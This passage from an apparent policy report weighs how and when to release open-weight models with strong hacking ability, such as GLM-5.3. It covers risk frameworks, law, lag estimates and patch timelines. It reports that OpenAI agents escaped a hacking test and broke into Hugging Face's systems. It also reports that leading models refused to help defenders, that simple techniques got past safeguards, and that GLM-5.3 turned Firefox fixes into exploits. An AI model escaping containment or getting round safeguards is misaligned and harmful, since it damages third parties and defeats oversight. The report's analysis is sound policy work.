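| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Staged or restricted access, or a hosted service while the developer considers publication |
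| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats or hacking | Suspend or postpone the release |

The condition for the green zone is too demanding for a refusal score alone to meet. But the framework gives no numbers for lower thresholds and calls for an overall judgement instead of a separate test on each dimension, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. The yellow zone is also ambiguous about staged release. If staging ends with a public download, the developer needs to show that the risk has fallen by then, because the download removes many of the controls that made the risk tolerable.

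To account for marginal risk, the framework reserves the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that exceed the best closed ones, and recommends lighter measures for those well below them. This creates another difficulty, which also applies to Moonshot's standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open-weight model could be behind the closed ones and still give many people a capability they could not get before.

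### How GLM-5.3 fits

The framework cites the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice but does not place the model in a zone. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and supplied three of its eight named contributors, so Z.ai is in effect citing its own release.

Tse and colleagues also give thin evidence for their claim that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite the company's statement of 14 August, which can show only what Z.ai planned, because it came two weeks before the weights. They write that API access came after the partners' evaluation, but ordinary customers could already use the API within days of the launch.

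Results are mixed across the four dimensions. The deployment environment became almost unrestricted once the weights were published, because Z.ai's licence requires a security review only for very large hosting companies.

The threat source is harder to assess. The model's size limits casual misuse, but a professional team could rent the hardware and share an altered version. Fine-tuning all of GLM-5.3 requires six servers, which together rent for about $4,900 a day. The $1 million budget that OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker would cover nearly seven months of rental.

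The main reason for concern is GLM-5.3's capability. It was much better at exploiting flaws than Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight rival in Z.ai's comparison. Under the framework, Z.ai's scores are only a starting point, because the company measured the model before anyone had tried to make it more dangerous. Anthropic later found that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards, so an assessor should also give little credit for refusals. Z.ai has not published enough to assess the biological risk.

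Societal resilience depends on how prepared defenders were. Some already had access to closed models that were better at exploitation. But most of the flaws on Z.ai's ledger were still under embargo four days after the launch, and nobody has published how many the maintainers had fixed by the time the weights could be downloaded.

At launch, GLM-5.3 fits the yellow zone fairly well, because Z.ai described clear dual-use risks and restricted the most sensitive functions. Publishing the weights two weeks later would require moving the model to the green zone, which requires evidence about maliciously fine-tuned versions. Z.ai's partners may have supplied this evidence privately. The public record does not show whether GLM-5.3 met the green condition, or whether Z.ai applied that condition in August, three months before the framework appeared.

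### Two other ways to decide

Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advise developers who plan to release the weights of a model near, at or above the frontier to begin with a closed service or limited access. They say developers should publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period and they are confident that they can manage the remaining risks. They recommend the longest and deepest evaluation for models above the frontier.

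Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer planning to publish weights can compare its model with other open models to decide whether it is near the frontier. By that measure, GLM-5.3 clearly was, though its overall score on ExploitBench trailed those of the best closed models. Z.ai followed the recommended order by offering the model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, but the safety testing between those steps matters more. xAI released Grok-1 in the same order, but Barrett and colleagues do not know what safety testing it did in between, so they cannot say whether the release met their standard.

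However, a period without incidents on a hosted service cannot replace a worst-case fine-tuning test, and Barrett and colleagues do not say how long that period should be.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download its weights, much as UK Biobank restricts access to sensitive medical data. Others could work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

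Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds with experts in fields such as biology. They give an example from 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published R1, which scored higher on general tests. They acknowledge that general scores do not measure the same dangers, but the case shows that one company's caution achieves little if another applies a different standard.

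Restricted downloads would carry the same risk of a leak as Meta's approach with LLaMA. The controlled environment avoids this risk but prevents some of the research that full access to the weights allows. Demonstrated safety is also hard to require if, as Krueger argues, tests can reveal danger but never rule it out. Someone would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a very strict standard would keep almost every advanced model closed.

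### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, calls for detailed records of each general-purpose model, including its licence, data, computing and energy use. Developers must store these records for at least ten years and provide them on request to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for free, open-source models without systemic risk.

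The exception does not cover a model with systemic risk, however open it is. According to Tse and colleagues, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. These duties would apply to GLM-5.3 if post-training took its training compute past the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K3 may also fall outside the exception because its licence requires some companies to seek permission for commercial use, which is hard to reconcile with "free and open-source".

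Some of these duties are hard to carry out after publication because a developer cannot see what private users do. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code therefore puts more emphasis on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. A company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can become the provider under the Act, with a provider's duties. This gives legitimate businesses a reason to test their fine-tuned versions, but it will not deter anonymous attackers.

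California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. Amid the 2026 debate over restricting open weights, the US federal government's voluntary framework for early government access so far does not cover them, though officials might extend it to them later.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe the rules as concerned mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous new abilities. China's cybersecurity standards committee has since called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, state prohibited uses and tell users about the risks of the models they download.

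Zhang found that governments had mostly enforced transparency about weapons and hacking risks, not prescribed specific technical safeguards. British and American government bodies have acknowledged that restricting publication is one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. The law is also unsettled on who is responsible when someone alters a published model and causes harm with it.

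## How the release strategies compare on risk and access

A developer that opens a hosted service and publishes the weights two weeks later gives outsiders almost everything an immediate release would, and it can still cancel the weight release during the wait. But two weeks is rarely enough time for defenders to find a software flaw, fix it and get the fix onto users' machines. Defenders who can use the best closed models get a longer head start, because open-weight models trail those models by roughly two to seven months.

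### Five strategies compared

| Strategy | Who can run, study and alter the model | What the developer can still stop | What defenders gain first | What independent researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate full release | Anyone with the hardware | Almost nothing, apart from use on cooperative hosts | Nothing | Usually only the training data and code |
| Hosted service first | Customers can use it at once; anyone with the hardware can study and alter it after the download | Misuse of the service, and the download until it happens | Days or weeks | The same, plus a short wait |
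| Vetted access only | Approved organisations can use it, usually without the weights | Any account, or the whole service | Months, until open models catch up | All access, unless the developer approves them |
| Partial release | Anyone with the hardware, without the withheld part or right | Use of the withheld part, if outsiders can't rebuild it | Nothing, unless the developer gives them the withheld part | Whatever the developer withholds |
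| Fully closed | Only the developer | Everything except theft | Only the fixes the developer shares | Everything except what the developer reports |

In the strict sense used in the table, a fully closed model never leaves the company. Most models called closed, including those in ChatGPT, run on a permanent hosted service. Their developers indefinitely keep the power to stop misuse, but researchers never get the weights.

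Hosts differ in how much they use that power. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser. They described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Claude models seem harder to misuse. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude with its safeguards on, although Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's.

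Vetted access gives defenders the longest lead. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes extending the programme to security companies, which can build the models into products that other organisations already use. Z.ai also vetted partners for GLM-5.3, but only until it released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary vetting with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

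Vetting leaves out people the developer does not select, such as independent researchers and small organisations. Even approved customers cannot do some research without the weights. UK AISI says this applies to some of its Model Transparency team's work.

A partial release protects the public only if outsiders can't restore the missing part. Restricting use through a licence protects the public even less. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

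### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-closed lag indicates how long defenders with access to the best closed models have before anyone can download a similar model. Raschka measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public, using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI uses its own combined index and averages the lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026.

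Mozilla estimated that the best open model was 4.4 months behind the best closed one. It used METR's estimates of the longest tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one could. That is about 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag was 0.8 × 5.5 months.

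Other groups measured hacking separately. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and tested it on simulated networks. CAISI, the US testing centre within NIST, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. Barry used a hacking version of Epoch's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks to estimate how long a hacking task models could complete.

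| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | The best in 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
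| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models generally | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The date of measurement explains part of the spread. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The gap is 93 days if counted to 3 December instead. Release-day lags also vary between models. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

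How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill tested. GLM-5.2 did better on short hacking tasks than on long attacks, where it tended to get stuck partway. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking. Epoch's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, but NIST found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

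Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a defender with vetted access to one of them would have a longer head start than 64 or 93 days.

The token limit used in testing also affects the results. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. If a low limit holds back the stronger model more than the weaker one, the lag will look shorter than it is.

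It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. For hacking, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. UK AISI also warns that two closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking in April 2026, after the release of the models that GLM-5.2 equalled. Those jumps may be one reason Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the high end.

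### What two weeks are worth

The holding periods of 11 to 14 days in mid-2026 were short compared with any of these lags. Raschka's figures already include these periods because they run to the day the weights became public. Moonshot's 11-day wait made up 12 per cent of Kimi K3's lag, and its 12-day wait made up 19 per cent of K3.1 Pro's. If Moonshot had published the weights immediately, the lags would have been 84 and 52 days. For GLM-5.3, 14 days is about 7 per cent of the lag Barry measured.

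Defenders without access to the best closed models have a head start only during the holding period, before the weights are released. Attackers can also open accounts on the hosted service during that time, but the host can monitor their use.

Two weeks is enough time to find many software flaws. Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview later found. Mozilla has an experienced security team and worked closely with Anthropic, so a volunteer project would probably handle far fewer.

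Getting fixes to users takes longer. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Firefox fixes in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* and found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and its release to users. Mozilla has since moved from roughly monthly to weekly updates. Microsoft normally releases Windows fixes once a month but can issue critical ones sooner. Its Autopatch service, which manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of devices and forces a restart on day 11.

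If a Windows engineer learned of a flaw on the first day of a two-week holding period and finished a fix three days later, the fix would wait about 15 days on average for the next monthly release, then up to 11 more for the forced restart. The last devices would get the fix on about day 29, two weeks after the weights came out. Xiao and colleagues say that companies typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws, and that fixes for medical devices and industrial equipment take even longer.

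According to Fasano and colleagues, the Glasswing partners had a much longer head start, several months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Repairs went more slowly. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures showing that by May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Maintainers were then early in the 90 days they usually get before the details become public, but that period is more than six times as long as Z.ai's wait.

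A developer could match this convention by waiting 90 days before publishing weights. That would have more than doubled the lag for K3.1 Pro, from 64 days to 142. Few developers that compete for users would accept such a delay, especially for a model that others might overtake in the meantime.

Fixes can also help attackers, because a published repair shows where the flaw was. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. But the repaired code of an open-source program is public, and capable models can work from it. Attackers used to need time and expertise to turn a fix into an exploit. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit after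 disclosure.

GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into exploits much faster. Ament and colleagues gave it up to 48 hours to build exploits from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. A rush of fixes in the last days of a holding period could therefore leave users exposed just as the weights become public.

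These results have limits. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, so a first attempt would cost an attacker more than $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, but these failed.

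Two weeks helps people more when they control the systems they need to repair. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman describes having an OpenAI model check his personal website, where it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. Larger organisations have more complicated systems, but they can at least install existing updates, close forgotten accounts and check their most exposed services without waiting for a software maker.

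### Recorded uses by defenders and attackers

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, according to Willison (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They had escaped from a test of hacking skill and got into Hugging Face's systems through methods including previously unknown flaws and leaked passwords. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its investigation because leading American models declined to help.

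This is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, whose requests may look like an attacker's. It also shows the value of a model that defenders can use without anyone's approval. It does not show that public weights were the only solution, because a company with vetted access could have used a less restricted closed model. Brockman advises security teams to get approval for OpenAI's defensive model before an incident. A company without that approval would have to apply during the incident.

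The agents that caused the break-in were running under OpenAI's control, so closed models also carry risks. Brockman acknowledges that the company had underestimated what its models could do.

Evidence of use by attackers is thinner. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. This finding alone doesn't show that open weights made the attack possible, because an open-source agent, which is a program that directs a model, can use a closed model through an API as easily as a downloaded one. The attackers are also unlikely to have used GLM-5.3, because its weights came out two weeks after the Axios report.

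Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. They were discussing models much weaker than GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues, who tested GLM-5.3 directly, make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Brockman's warning and Z.ai's "open shield"

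Brockman argued in August 2026 that years of hurried work had left flaws in every company's systems and that AI was making them easier to find. OpenAI gave trusted defenders access to AI's hacking capabilities first so that they could repair these flaws, but he expected open-weight models, only a few months behind, to make similar capabilities available to everyone soon. Brockman thought AI might eventually favour defenders, for example by writing more secure code and proving mathematically that it is safe, but he saw danger in the period before defenders caught up.

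GLM-5.3's success against Firefox supports Brockman's prediction about capability, though it took place in a laboratory and does not show that criminals have done the same. OpenAI, however, competes with open-weight developers and sells the tools Brockman recommends. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, since Kimi K3 failed to hijack the target in any of 41 browser-attack tasks. That argument looks weaker now because GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting flaws.

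Z.ai responded that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and must also have an "open shield". Anyone can search open-source code for flaws, including attackers with access to a strong closed model. The volunteers who maintain that code often have little money and may never get into a vetted-access programme. Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' prices, a 100-million-token attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and the two models made similar progress. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but completed fewer steps.

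Attackers benefit from the same low prices. Z.ai could also provide some of the protection without publishing any weights, because its programme for maintainers uses a GLM model to scan their projects, and that model can run on Z.ai's servers. Public weights help defenders who cannot send their code or evidence to an outside company, or whose requests a host might refuse, but they add little for a maintainer whose code is already public.

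### Independence and commercial interest

Other arguments for open weights concern control more than security. An organisation that depends on one vendor can lose access to a model when the vendor withdraws it, raises the price or changes its rules. Mozilla gives examples of people who needed models that no large company was likely to sell them. A broadcaster in New Zealand built speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases with a model that works offline on a phone.

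The independence that open models give users has drawbacks. In a survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, and the most common complaint was the cost of computing. The strongest examples also involve small, specialised models that pose little hacking risk. They support publishing most models, but provide little evidence about whether a developer should publish its most dangerous one immediately. A two-week wait would hardly affect a broadcaster that plans to use a model for years.

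Mark Zuckerberg published an essay on AI and its governance in August 2026, when Meta announced its return to open weights. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), the essay aimed to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies keep their best models closed and have lobbied the US government for help against Chinese open-weight competitors and against rivals that train on their models' outputs. This is some reason to suspect that warnings about open weights also serve commercial interests.

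Meta also has commercial interests, and two months later it kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. The motive behind a warning doesn't determine whether it is true, and the tests by Epoch and government institutes are better evidence than either side's statements.

Some critics of open weights object on economic grounds. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought American laboratories would be making a mistake if they gave up on open weights, because companies and developers around the world might then adopt Chinese models.

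### Marginal risk when rivals keep publishing

Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk argument is probably the strongest case for publishing a model that is less capable than the best available. Withholding such a model denies everyone its benefits without protecting anyone from harms that existing tools already make possible. The same argument counts against releasing a model that does add to the danger.

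GLM-5.3's release added a lot to what people could run without a host's supervision, even though the model was well behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws. Comparing it only with those models could make the release seem to add little.

Small additions can also build up quickly. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test. Kimi K3 added about 8 points in July, and GLM-5.3 added another 22 in August. The best open-weight score more than doubled in about ten weeks, although each model was well behind the closed ones when it came out. A developer that compares its model only with the previous month's best would miss most of this rise. Also comparing it with what people could download a year earlier would make the accumulated change easier to see.

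Delaying a release also achieves little if a rival immediately publishes an equivalent model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just issued a warning about AI. Uren took it to mean that they no longer thought it possible to keep skills like those of Mythos from malicious users.

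The objection is strongest against permanent restriction by a single company. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, people could still have downloaded K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 68 days after GLM-5.3's release. K3.1 Pro appears to be at least as good at hacking, so Z.ai could have kept that level of skill from the public for about ten weeks at most. That is five times as long as the actual wait and long enough for many Firefox and Windows fixes to reach users, so a temporary restriction can be worthwhile even if a rival's release eventually makes it useless.

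A shared holding period would reduce the problem, since no developer would lose users to a rival that published sooner. Moonshot and Z.ai already waited 11 to 14 days to publish the weights of their largest models, apparently without an agreement. Extending the wait to a month or more would be harder, because any developer that published early could attract the others' users, and the others' delays would protect the public only until that developer's weights came out.
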